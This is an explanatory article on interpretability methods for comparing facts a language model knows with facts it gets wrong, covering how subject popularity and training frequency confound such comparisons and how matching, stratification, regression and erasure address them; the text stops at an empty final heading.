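# Comparing known and unknown facts inside language models: confounds and matched controls

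## How researchers compare facts a model knows with facts it does not

Large language models answer many factual questions correctly and many others wrongly, usually in the same fluent tone. One way researchers look for the cause of the errors is to ask a model many questions, sort them by whether it answered correctly, and search for something inside the model that differs between the two groups. This method has produced several candidate explanations of factual error, as well as detectors meant to flag false answers from the model's internal state. It works well only if the groups differ in what the model knows and in little else, but in practice they differ in many other ways.

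*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses Barack Obama and Brenda Johnston as examples. A model can complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Honolulu. It may complete the same sentence about Brenda Johnston, of whom it has learned nothing, with Portland. Suppose a researcher finds that the vector the model builds for Obama is longer than the one for Johnston. The stored birthplace might explain the difference, but Obama's name also appears far more often in the training text, the name Brenda Johnston fits many people, and the model probably puts most of its probability on one city for Obama and spreads it over many for Johnston. Each of these could change a vector's length, whether or not the model has stored a birthplace.

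In this literature, a fact consists of a subject (Barack Obama), a relation (born in) and an answer (Honolulu). The known group contains the facts a model answers correctly under a study's labelling rule, and the unknown group contains those it answers wrongly. These labels describe the model's answers, but researchers are investigating what the model has stored, and a correct answer is only indirect evidence of that.

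### Three steps from question to answer

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and a stack of layers revises that vector. Each layer adds two things:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time and seems to supply much of the factual knowledge in most models studied so far. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the prompt's final token into a probability for every possible next token.

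In the accepted account, a language model recalls a fact in three steps. Early layers add information about the subject to its hidden state, so that the last token of "Barack Obama" encodes Honolulu, Chicago and many other associations. Attention in the middle layers moves this information to the final token of the prompt. The upper layers then extract the requested attribute.

Much of the evidence comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They ran about 1,200 prompts through each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and blocked attention from the final token to the subject's tokens a few layers at a time. Blocking it in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. They also read the subject's hidden state as if it were an output and checked its top 50 words against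 Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the later layers, close to half of the words matched. Switching off early MLPs in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 per cent. In 68 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the eventual answer was already the top word in what attention added to the final token.

The middle step in the original account differs a little from the version now in circulation. In the original, information about the relation reaches the final token first, and attention heads then use it to extract the attribute from the subject's hidden state. Extracting the attribute and carrying it to the final token are largely one operation, so weak attention may not be purely a failure to carry the attribute.

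Later experiments support the general account but suggest that its details are less fixed. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports activity at the same two sites, early layers at the subject and later layers at the final token, in every language model it tests. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found that LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B usually need several layers, often not neighbouring ones, to prepare a subject for a given question. Most facts also had at least one backup route through other layers. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports an additional route, directly from the date to the final token, when a prompt names a date.

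The relative contributions of attention and MLPs are less settled. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) conclude that early attention contributes more than the MLPs do in Qwen-based models, but their own tests partly conflict. Disabling the attention layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B where the effect was most concentrated reduced the effect by 8 per cent, while disabling the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 84 per cent. A measurement at one fixed layer, or of one type of component, may detect the process in one model and miss it in another.

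Geva and colleagues, Hochman and colleagues, and Choe and colleagues kept only prompts that the models completed correctly, so the resulting account describes only successful completions. The obvious next move is to look for the step that fails when a model does not know the fact.

### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as whether the answer will be right, from a model's hidden states. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, fits one at every layer, using the hidden state of the last prompt token before the model has produced a word. A successful probe shows that a classifier can find the information in the hidden states, but not whether the model uses it.

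Researchers usually score a probe by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random known fact above a random unknown one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

A hidden state mixes many properties. To separate them, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature and ideally responds to one recognisable property. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names.

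Activation patching tests causes more directly. The researcher copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. For example, in the prompt "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", the researcher might replace the hidden state for Gates with the one for Angela Merkel. If the output changes from English to German, the copied state carried enough information to change the answer.

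### The standard comparison

Cheang and colleagues followed every step of the usual design. They collected 12,293 facts about people from the database Wikidata, covering fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, and had LLaMA-3-8B complete a prompt for each with its most probable answer. A program extracted the answer and compared it with the true one. When the two did not match, they used a second language model to judge whether the answer was correct. This gave 3,506 correct answers and 8,787 wrong ones.

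They then divided the wrong answers into two groups, which most studies don't do. They blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the output shifted. If it shifted more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the wrong answer an associated hallucination, meaning that the model relied on something it had learned about the subject, as when it places Obama's birth in Chicago. They called the rest unassociated hallucinations, such as the answer Portland for Johnston.

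After forming the groups, a researcher can compare their averages or train a probe to tell them apart. Cheang and colleagues did both. In the middle layers, the norm of the subject's hidden state was on average about 5 per cent smaller for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers. A probe on the final token, trained on 1,000 examples of each kind and tested on 200 of each, distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.93.

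The same study also ranked the facts by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects, without using the model, and reached 0.87. This doesn't prove that the probe detects popularity rather than the model's knowledge, but a high score alone can't rule that out.

### Rules for calling a fact known

The comparison depends on how facts are sorted into known and unknown, and studies use quite different rules. The simplest rule checks the model's answer to a single prompt. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) counts a fact as known when the right answer appears within the first eight tokens of the model's most probable continuation. This rule classified 64 of 200 facts as known for Qwen2.5-1.5B. That count is a lower bound on the facts the model has stored, since it may have stored a fact and still begin its continuation with other words.

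Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ask each question many times. They put it to Google's PaLM 2-S after ten different sets of worked examples, and each time take the most probable answer plus 16 random samples. The results sort facts into four grades:

| Grade | Most probable answer | Random samples | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
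| HighlyKnown | always right | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

When asked for the capital of Toledo District, for instance, the model sometimes answered Belmopan and sometimes, correctly, Punta Gorda. A single-answer rule has to classify such facts as either known or unknown. It would put every WeaklyKnown fact and some MaybeKnown facts in the unknown group, so at least about a third of that group would be facts the model can sometimes produce. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applies the same scheme with 20 prompt variants and still puts 38 per cent of its facts in the middle grades.

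More attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. "What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?" counts as WeaklyKnown because the model's sampled answers included the right one, journalist, along with wrong ones such as musician. With 160 tries and a fairly short list of common professions, that is weak evidence that the model has stored the fact.

Other researchers test more than one fact about an entity or more than one wording of a question. Ferrando and colleagues count an entity as known if the model gets at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it gets none right. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, require the answer to be among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the question. They then discard answers that the model could have reached from a shallow cue. For example, a model can say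 that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden only because her name looks Swedish.

Such guesses are common enough to affect the comparison. Saynova and colleagues inspected 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, from a collection that Geva and colleagues also used. They judged that the model probably relied on such cues for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for it to have memorised. In exact recall, the middle-layer MLPs at the subject mattered most, consistent with the three-step account, but when the model guessed or relied on cues, the late MLPs at the final token were critical. Averaging over a known group that contains many guesses therefore mixes more than one process.

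Conversely, the unknown group can include facts the model knows. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, found across models and datasets that models often answer wrongly even when they have the required knowledge. Refusals can also end up in this group. Of Kazei's 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined the other 147. A grader with only two labels counts refusals as errors, yet a probe distinguished refusals from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.94.

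Graders make systematic mistakes. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write conclusions to logic problems, a different task from recall but with the same grading problem. Keyword matching passed 15.7 per cent of the conclusions, while stricter judging by two large models passed 5.5 per cent. Keyword labels depend partly on the surface features of an answer, so a probe that detects those features will score well against the labels even if it has found nothing related to truth.

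### Confounds, mediators and colliders

The Obama and Johnston problem would remain even if the labels were perfect. A causal diagram helps explain it using five quantities: training frequency (how often a subject or fact appears in the training text), stored knowledge, the internal signal a researcher measures, output confidence (the probability the model gives to its answer) and correctness. An arrow from one quantity to another means that the first influences the second.

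- training frequency → stored knowledge → confidence → correctness
- training frequency → internal signal → confidence
- stored knowledge → internal signal

Most comparisons are meant to measure how knowing a fact affects a model's internal signal. Training frequency can also affect that signal directly, which confounds the comparison. For example, a name that appeared thousands of times in training may leave a trace of familiarity whether or not the model learned the person's birthplace.

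Training frequency is therefore a confound, a property that affects both correctness and the internal measurement. It makes the signal differ between the known and unknown groups even if the disputed causal link doesn't exist. Kazei describes a more obvious case, in which test sets mix easy questions with questions about events after the model's training ended. A probe for correctness can do well on such a set just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Researchers can address this with a matched control, which compares known and unknown facts that are alike in the suspected confound.

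Matching known and unknown facts on every variable would be a mistake. The model's confidence, for example, is a mediator, a step on the causal path from stored knowledge to the answer. If researchers compare only facts with equal confidence, they remove part of the effect they are studying along with the confounds.

Confidence is also a collider, meaning a common effect of two causes, in this case stored knowledge and the internal signal. Selecting on a collider creates a link between its causes. Among equally confident answers, those with little stored knowledge behind them must have another source of confidence, and a strong sense-of-familiarity signal is a likely one. Correctness can act in the same way. An answer may be right because the model stored the fact or because the fact was easy to guess, so the facts in the known group that the model never stored will tend to be guessable ones.

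Comparing facts the model gets right with facts it gets wrong shows that known and unknown facts differ inside the model. It is harder to tell which internal differences remain when the facts are otherwise alike. Those that might remain are weaker processing of the subject, weaker attention to it, features that respond to recognised entities, and hidden states that predict whether the answer will be right.

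## How a false difference arises and how matching removes it

An internal signal that tracks only the popularity of the subject can look like a sign of knowledge. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 facts, half are about popular subjects and half are about obscure ones. The model answers 80 per cent of the popular half correctly and 20 per cent of the obscure half. The signal, which could be the length of the subject's hidden state, is 1.0 for every popular subject and 0.6 for every obscure one, whether the answer is right or wrong.

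| Subjects | Signal | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1.0 | 400 | 100 |
| Obscure | 0.6 | 100 | 400 |

Popular subjects make up four fifths of the known group and one fifth of the unknown group, so the average signals are:

- known group: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92
- unknown group: 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

The AUROC also looks good. If every known fact is paired with every unknown one, 64 per cent of the pairs have a known fact with a popular subject and an unknown fact with an obscure one, so the signal ranks them correctly. In 32 per cent, both subjects are popular or both are obscure, and the signals tie, which counts as half a success. In the remaining 4 per cent, the ranking is backwards. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

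*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple formula for this number. The paper studies what a medical image reveals about a patient beyond the diagnosis, which poses the same statistical problem. It shows that class membership alone gives an AUROC of ½ + d/2. Here d is the difference between the groups' shares of popular subjects, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.80. A signal that scored higher would have to contain information about correctness beyond the popularity class. A lower-scoring signal might contain such information too, but only a comparison within each class would reveal it.

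The false difference disappears within each class. Known and unknown facts both average 1.0 for popular subjects and 0.6 for obscure subjects, and the AUROC is 0.50 in each class.

Balancing the whole sample doesn't have this effect. The example already contains as many popular subjects as obscure ones. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), a study of how models settle on an answer, takes about a third of its subjects from each of three popularity bands, based on the number of Wikipedia language editions. This ensures that the sample includes obscure subjects, but pooling the bands and comparing right answers with wrong ones would still mean comparing mostly popular subjects with mostly obscure ones.

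### What an imperfect measure of popularity leaves behind

Researchers usually want to control for training frequency but have only a proxy, such as page views. Suppose the proxy misfiles 10 per cent of each class. The bin labelled popular now holds 450 popular subjects and 50 obscure ones. Only 10 of its 370 correct answers concern obscure subjects, against 40 of its 130 wrong answers. The averages inside that bin are:

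- known: (360 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.6) / 370 = 0.99
- unknown: (90 × 1.0 + 40 × 0.6) / 130 = 0.88

The other bin has the same gap of 0.11, so matching on a proxy that is right nine times in ten has removed only about half of the false difference.

| Share misfiled | Gap left after the control | AUROC left after the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.72 |
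| 50% (useless proxy) | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the same problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Hot days raise both, and in their simulated data the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure, only reduces it to 0.33. A false link remained after this second control in 92 per cent of 10,000 repeats.

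More data makes this worse, because a test on a larger sample detects the leftover association more reliably. In one of their settings, with 30,000 observations and fairly weak correlations of 0.2, a test that should give false positives 5 per cent of the time gives them 25 per cent of the time when the measure has a reliability of 0.8, and 76 per cent of the time when the reliability is 0.4. Large sets of automatically generated questions are at risk of this problem.

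The size of the leftover follows from the correlations. In the model that Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, analyse, a signal and an outcome are related only through a confound, and the correlation left after controlling for a noisy measure of it is:

a × b × (1 − r) / √((1 − r a²)(1 − r b²))

Here a and b are the true confound's correlations with the signal and the outcome, and r is the reliability of the measure, the share of its variance that reflects the true confound. In the example with 10 per cent misfiled, a = 1, b = 0.6 and r = 0.64, so controlling for the measure reduces the correlation between signal and correctness from 0.60 to 0.41.

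Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives were most common when the confound was measured with moderate reliability, which would imply that a poor control can be worse than a very poor one. Zoh and colleagues attribute this to an assumption that the signal and the confound are measured with equal noise. When the signal is measured exactly, a noisier control always leaves more of the confound's effect in the results. Language models are probably closer to this case, since a researcher can read a hidden state exactly but can only estimate how often a name appeared in training.

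A matched gap of 0.11 is therefore ambiguous, because a real effect of 0.11 with a perfectly measured popularity class would produce the same result. Repeating the comparison with better proxies is a useful check. If the gap keeps shrinking, as it does going up the table, leftover popularity is a likely explanation, whereas a real difference becomes more plausible if the gap settles at some value.

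### Strata and matched pairs

Stratifying means sorting facts into bands of the confound and averaging the differences inside them:

adjusted gap = sum over bands of (weight of band) × (known average − unknown average)

He and colleagues weight each band's AUROC by its number of known–unknown pairs. They also recommend looking at the bands separately, because an average can hide a band where the signal works well.

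Subjects within a wide band still vary in popularity, and the known facts will tend to have the more popular ones. For this reason, *Checking assumptions*, a methods paper from health research, treats the information lost by cutting a continuous variable in two as residual confounding. Narrow bands avoid the problem but leave too few facts in each band, especially when matching on several confounds at once. Five bands each for popularity, name length and question wording already make 125 cells.

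*Learning to Read Out* (2026) addresses this problem in a study of how a small model, Pythia-160M, develops during training. To check whether probes for word categories detect more than superficial properties, it replaces each category with random tokens matched on frequency, length, vector length and several other measures. When no tokens are available for a given combination of these measures, it relaxes the match. This is a reasonable compromise, but the control is weakest in those cases, so readers need to know how many there were. The study also estimates frequency from a separate set of text instead of the training corpus.

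Pairwise matching takes each known fact and finds an unknown one with nearly the same values of the confounds. With many confounds, exact partners become rare, so researchers often match on a propensity score instead:

propensity = estimated probability that a fact is known, given its confounds

Two facts with the same propensity score may still differ in popularity and name length. These differences should cancel out across many pairs, but only if the model that estimates the score is adequate, so the researcher has to check after matching that the groups are similar on each confound. The score must exclude the internal signal under study. Whether it should include output confidence depends on the causal question.

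Matching can discard much of the data. In the invented example, the popular class has 400 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the obscure class has the reverse. One-to-one matching within each class keeps 200 pairs in total and discards 600 of the 1,000 facts.

A stronger confound leaves even fewer matched pairs. Suppose the model answered 99 per cent of the popular half correctly and 1 per cent of the obscure half. Each half would provide only five usable pairs, and each pair would depend on an unusual case, either a famous subject the model got wrong or an obscure one it got right. Grading errors are concentrated in these small groups. If the grader misjudged 2 per cent of answers, about 10 of the 495 correct popular answers would be marked wrong, outnumbering the five that really were wrong. The matched comparison in the popular half would then mostly pair correct answers with other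 correct answers, and could show no difference even if a real one existed. When right and wrong answers barely overlap in popularity, it is better to restrict the conclusion to the popularity range where both are common.

Discarding facts can also bias a probe in the other direction. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) tried to predict gender from the brain scans of 217 people while controlling for brain size. They dropped people until size and gender no longer correlated, but accuracy did not fall as it should have. In simulations, they found that this was because the dropped cases tended to be the hard ones to classify. Matched facts may also be unusually easy to classify, so a probe's score on them may not apply to the full set.

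### Regression and baselines

Regression keeps all the facts. It fits an equation such as:

signal = constant + b × known + c × popularity + error

Here known is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the difference that remains after the adjustment. With the true popularity class, the invented example gives b = 0 and c = 0.4. With 10 per cent put in the wrong class, it gives b = 0.11, the same difference that remains after stratifying, so the choice of method does not correct for a bad proxy.

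The equation also assumes that the signal changes linearly with popularity. Suppose there are three equally large popularity levels, coded 0, 1 and 2. The signal is 0 at the lowest level and 1 at the other two, and accuracy is 10, 80 and 90 per cent. Popularity again explains the whole signal, so stratifying by level gives a gap of zero, but a linear regression gives b = 0.25. Signal and accuracy both level off as popularity rises, so correctness is correlated with the part of the signal that the straight line misses, which makes b positive. Separate terms for each level would solve the problem here. But where one group has almost no facts at some level, regression makes up for the missing data by extending the line, and the output doesn't show this.

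For a probe, researchers usually ask how much the hidden state adds to a baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, distinguish two versions:

- difference in scores = score(hidden state) − score(baseline)
- conditional gain = score(baseline + hidden state) − score(baseline)

A hidden state might contain something new about correctness but lack part of what the baseline has. The difference in scores is then lower because of what is missing, while the conditional gain measures only what the hidden state adds. Judging by the simple difference, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in RoBERTa's later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the isolated word fades, while the rest persists into much deeper layers.

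The result can depend on whether we compare hidden states with a baseline or add them to it. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a baseline of token probabilities and question features predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states alone reach 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raises its score by about 0.05.

Errors in the baseline affect even the conditional gain. In the invented example with 10 per cent misfiled, the popularity proxy predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.74. The signal reaches 0.80 only because it tracks popularity better than the proxy does, so the gain of 0.06 reflects no knowledge of any individual fact. A gain of that size is weak evidence of such knowledge unless the baseline includes good measures of the likely confounds.

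Nobody can list all the confounds in a question, so Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, use a second model as the baseline. This model is a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which presumably stores few facts. A probe on its encoding of the question alone predicts whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. They subtract this AUROC from that of a probe on Llama's hidden states and treat the difference as Llama's awareness of its knowledge.

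The difference between the probe's score and the baseline's depends on the test questions. On the ParaRel dataset, the probe has an AUROC of 0.89 and the baseline 0.83. When Seo and colleagues test on topics absent from the training questions, the probe falls to 0.70 and the baseline to 0.58, so the difference grows from 0.06 to 0.13. They take this to mean that the probe relies more on the model's own information when shortcuts are weaker. Part of the increase may occur because a baseline of 0.83 leaves less room for improvement than one of 0.58. A difference in AUROC can show that a hidden state adds information to the baseline, but it doesn't measure how much of the probe's information concerns knowledge.

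### Removing popularity from the hidden state

Instead of adjusting the comparison, a researcher can try to remove the confound from the hidden states and train the probe on what remains. Confound regression does this one coordinate at a time:

corrected coordinate = coordinate − (its value predicted from the confound)

Snoek and colleagues found that fitting this correction on the whole dataset made accuracy too low, sometimes below chance. Refitting it within each training fold and applying it to the held-out part gave plausible results. *Family lexicon*, a brain study of how people represent familiar and famous names, corrects for name length this way. The researchers could match the famous names for length in advance, but not the names from participants' own lives.

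After such a correction, a nonlinear probe can do better than before because the correction itself has added information about the confound to the features. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-leakage*, tested an extreme case in which the confound they removed was the label they wanted to predict. On a set of bank records, the AUROC of a small decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98. It also reached 0.98 after they shuffled the features, which destroyed any real information. This happens partly because many features take only a few values. If a feature is 0 or 1 and the correction subtracts 0.3 in one group and 0.4 in the other, each of the four resulting values identifies the group. Sparse autoencoder features look vulnerable to this because each is exactly zero on most inputs, and the correction turns every zero into a number that depends on popularity.

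*LEACE* (2023) works on the whole vector at once. It rests on a theorem: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a concept if, and only if, every class of that concept has the same average vector. The method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change:

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − average x)

W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers on the data used for the fit.

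It also applies to the population as a whole, which causes trouble when popularity and correctness go together. Imagine a hidden state with one coordinate for popularity (+1 or −1) and one for correctness (+1 or −1), with the accuracy rates of the invented example. Erasing popularity leaves a single combination, correctness − 0.6 × popularity:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0.4 | −1.6 |
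| Obscure | 1.6 | −0.4 |

Both popularity classes now average zero, so the erasure has met its criterion. Yet among the correct answers, the values 0.4 and 1.6 still separate popular from obscure perfectly. He and colleagues prove that whenever the two labels are associated, erasure over the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the unwanted attribute readable among cases with the same task label. They found the attribute still readable in this way in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces. Their alternative equalises the averages separately within each task label. Here it would delete the popularity coordinate and keep the correctness coordinate, but the facts used to fit it must be labelled for both popularity and correctness.

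### Choosing the layer and checking the procedure

Matching leaves fewer facts to test, and a transformer has many layers and heads to search, so the best result can look good by chance. With 200 known and 200 unknown test facts and no real signal, an AUROC typically differs from 0.50 by about 0.03. The best of 32 independent layers would average about 0.56, and the best of 1,024 independent attention heads about 0.59. Real layers and heads resemble one another, so the inflation is smaller, but not zero. Kazei notes that comparing the best of 29 layers for the probe with the best of only four baselines favours the probe, and finds, using shuffled labels, that margins of about one percentage point are not meaningful.

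*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls it circular analysis to use the same data both to choose what to test and to test it. Reusing data is not always harmful, and *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to a blanket ban. It quotes an earlier definition under which reuse is a problem only if the choice and the test are linked when there is no effect. For example, picking the layer with the largest gap between known and unknown facts and then reporting that gap is circular, but picking the layer with the largest activations, without looking at the labels, would usually be harmless. The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of facts and measure the gap once on another, or to repeat the entire search with shuffled labels.

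A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines* describes how Alzheimer's researchers test one method after another on the same patients, so that selection happens across the whole field. Popular question sets carry the same risk.

In *The same analysis approach* (2017), Görgen, Hebart and colleagues recommend testing the full procedure by running the identical analysis on the confounds themselves and on simulated data. This can reveal unexpected results, such as below-chance accuracy after careful balancing. That can happen because even when a confound is perfectly balanced overall, setting some cases aside for testing can tilt the training set one way and the test set the other. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* applies the idea to sex and recruitment site. Besides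 predicting drinking from brain scans, it predicts sex and site from the scans, and drinking from sex and site. The equivalent for language models would be to try predicting correctness from popularity alone after matching, where success would mean that the matching had failed.

### Why an intervention needs matching too

Activation patching does not remove the need for matching, because the copied state contains more than the fact of interest. If patching changes the answer, a confound in the question set could still explain the change.

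If Barack Obama's hidden state replaces Brenda Johnston's, the model may answer Honolulu with high confidence. That answer is good evidence that Obama's state contains his birthplace. The rise in confidence is much weaker evidence about knowledge, because Obama's name is also familiar, and familiarity alone might make the model confident. The experiment also doesn't show why the model failed on Johnston, since her birthplace was never in Obama's state. A better test would use the state of someone as famous as Obama whose birthplace the model gets wrong. If that state raises confidence or strengthens attention just as much, familiarity is enough to explain the effect. Later designs control for more by keeping the subject or the question the same.

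Steering has a different weakness. It shows the effect of adding a chosen direction to the hidden state, which may differ from what that direction tracks in ordinary use. Kazei found three directions in Qwen3-1.7B that turned most wrong answers into ones that began like refusals, although the directions lay 50 to 81 degrees apart. Making the model start with the refusal wording, without editing the hidden state, produced the same share of full refusals, about one in three. One version of the probe direction separated refusals from wrong answers as well as any other, but steering with it had the weakest effect.

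Large pushes can also disrupt a model whatever their direction. *The Shape of Wisdom* therefore sets every push to a fixed share of the typical hidden-state length and compares it with a push of the same size in a random direction. In Kazei's test on Gemma 2 2B, a push of about a third of that length turned 30 per cent of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for two random directions.

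Steering with a random direction controls for the effect of disturbing the model's activations, but not for popularity. A direction computed from popular known facts and obscure unknown ones will include familiarity, however well it steers the model. To separate knowledge from familiarity, a researcher could compute the direction from known and unknown facts matched for popularity, then compare its effect with that of a second direction, computed from popular and obscure subjects that the model answers questions about equally accurately.

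## Subject popularity and training frequency

Accuracy also rises with popularity in real question sets, though less steeply than in the invented example. The classic evidence comes from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata for *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). The questions cover 16 relations, such as occupation, director and country. The study measures a subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article, and it tested ten models from the OPT, GPT-Neo and GPT-3 families.

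For almost every relation, models were more likely to answer correctly when the subject was more popular. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B and 0.4 for GPT-3 davinci-003, compared with 0.6 in the invented example. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects, so popularity can be a stronger confound in a better model. GPT-3 answered 35 per cent of all the questions correctly, but only 19 per cent of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. The much smaller GPT-Neo 6B answered 15 per cent of those correctly.

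The effect of popularity also depends on the relation. Accuracy on questions about directors rose steadily with page views, while accuracy on questions about countries was high regardless of page views, probably because a name often suggests the country. If a known group pools the two relations, its obscure subjects will come mostly from the country questions, where the answer was easy to guess.

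Frontier models store far more than GPT-3 did, but popularity still affects their answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 newer models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point. They counted it as directly recalled if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse, without extended reasoning. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro:

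| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts directly recalled | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode obscure facts eleven times as often as popular ones, but such failures were rare. By these figures, it had encoded about six in seven of the obscure facts it could not recall directly. That share may partly reflect a stricter recall test, which requires success on all four questions, while success on either of two prompts counts as encoding. Even so, an unknown group from a model like this consists largely of facts the model has stored but fails to retrieve.

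The popularity effect can change direction depending on the scoring method. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 entities into three popularity bands by how many statements Wikidata holds about them. GPT-5.4 produced 34 per cent of the facts for the least popular band and 47 per cent for the most popular, but the share of its output that was true fell from 69 to 62 per cent. If researchers labelled only the statements a model produces, popular subjects would be over-represented in the unknown group.

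Which facts count as obscure also depends on the model. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models on facts from seven grades of obscurity and found that accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of parameter count. The popularity range where right and wrong answers are both common, which is where matching works best, will therefore differ between small and large models.

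### The subject, the answer and the pair

Page views measure only the subject's popularity, but a model learns Dante's birthplace from text that mentions both Dante and Florence. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that contain both a question's subject and its answer in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). As this count rose from 10 to 10,000, BLOOM-176B's accuracy on trivia questions rose from 25 per cent to above 55 per cent.

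Counts of the subject alone, or of the answer alone, also correlated with accuracy. The correlation disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. This suggests that the single counts predict accuracy mainly because they correlate with the joint count. However, accuracy on such rare facts is low, so there is little variation for any measure to predict.

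Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, compared the three kinds of popularity directly. They used Wikidata links for single entities and shared Wikipedia articles for pairs. For Llama-3-8B, the rank correlations with accuracy were:

| Question | Subject | Answer | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed this film? | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
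| Who performed this song? | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Where was this basketball player born? | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The pair gave the strongest correlation in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The basketball questions were an exception for Llama-3 and Qwen2, which both got most of them wrong. When such a model hasn't learned where a player comes from, it tends to name a well-known city, so it is more likely to be right about players from well-known cities. Answer popularity in this case measures how easy the fact is to guess, so it needs its own control.

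Neither study compared these measures with page views on a model whose training text was fully labelled. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the entities mentioned in every passage of English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team" or "he", then trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters on that text. This let them count the passages that mention a subject, an answer or both, and compare those counts with the page views of each.

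The joint count, which measures how often a question's subject and answer appear together, tracked accuracy on PopQA best. This was also true for OLMo-2-1B, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, whose training data included far more than Wikipedia. The LMEnt models answered 7.4 per cent of PopQA questions correctly overall, but 66 per cent of those whose subject and answer often appear together.

Even an exact count of the passages that mention both subject and answer leaves much unexplained about which facts a model knows. Between checkpoints, the largest LMEnt model forgot some facts that had appeared in over 1,000 passages and learned others that had appeared in ten or fewer. Among the most frequent facts, those it answered correctly had more often appeared with both names written out, so the wording of a fact may matter as well as its frequency.

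### What each measure leaves out

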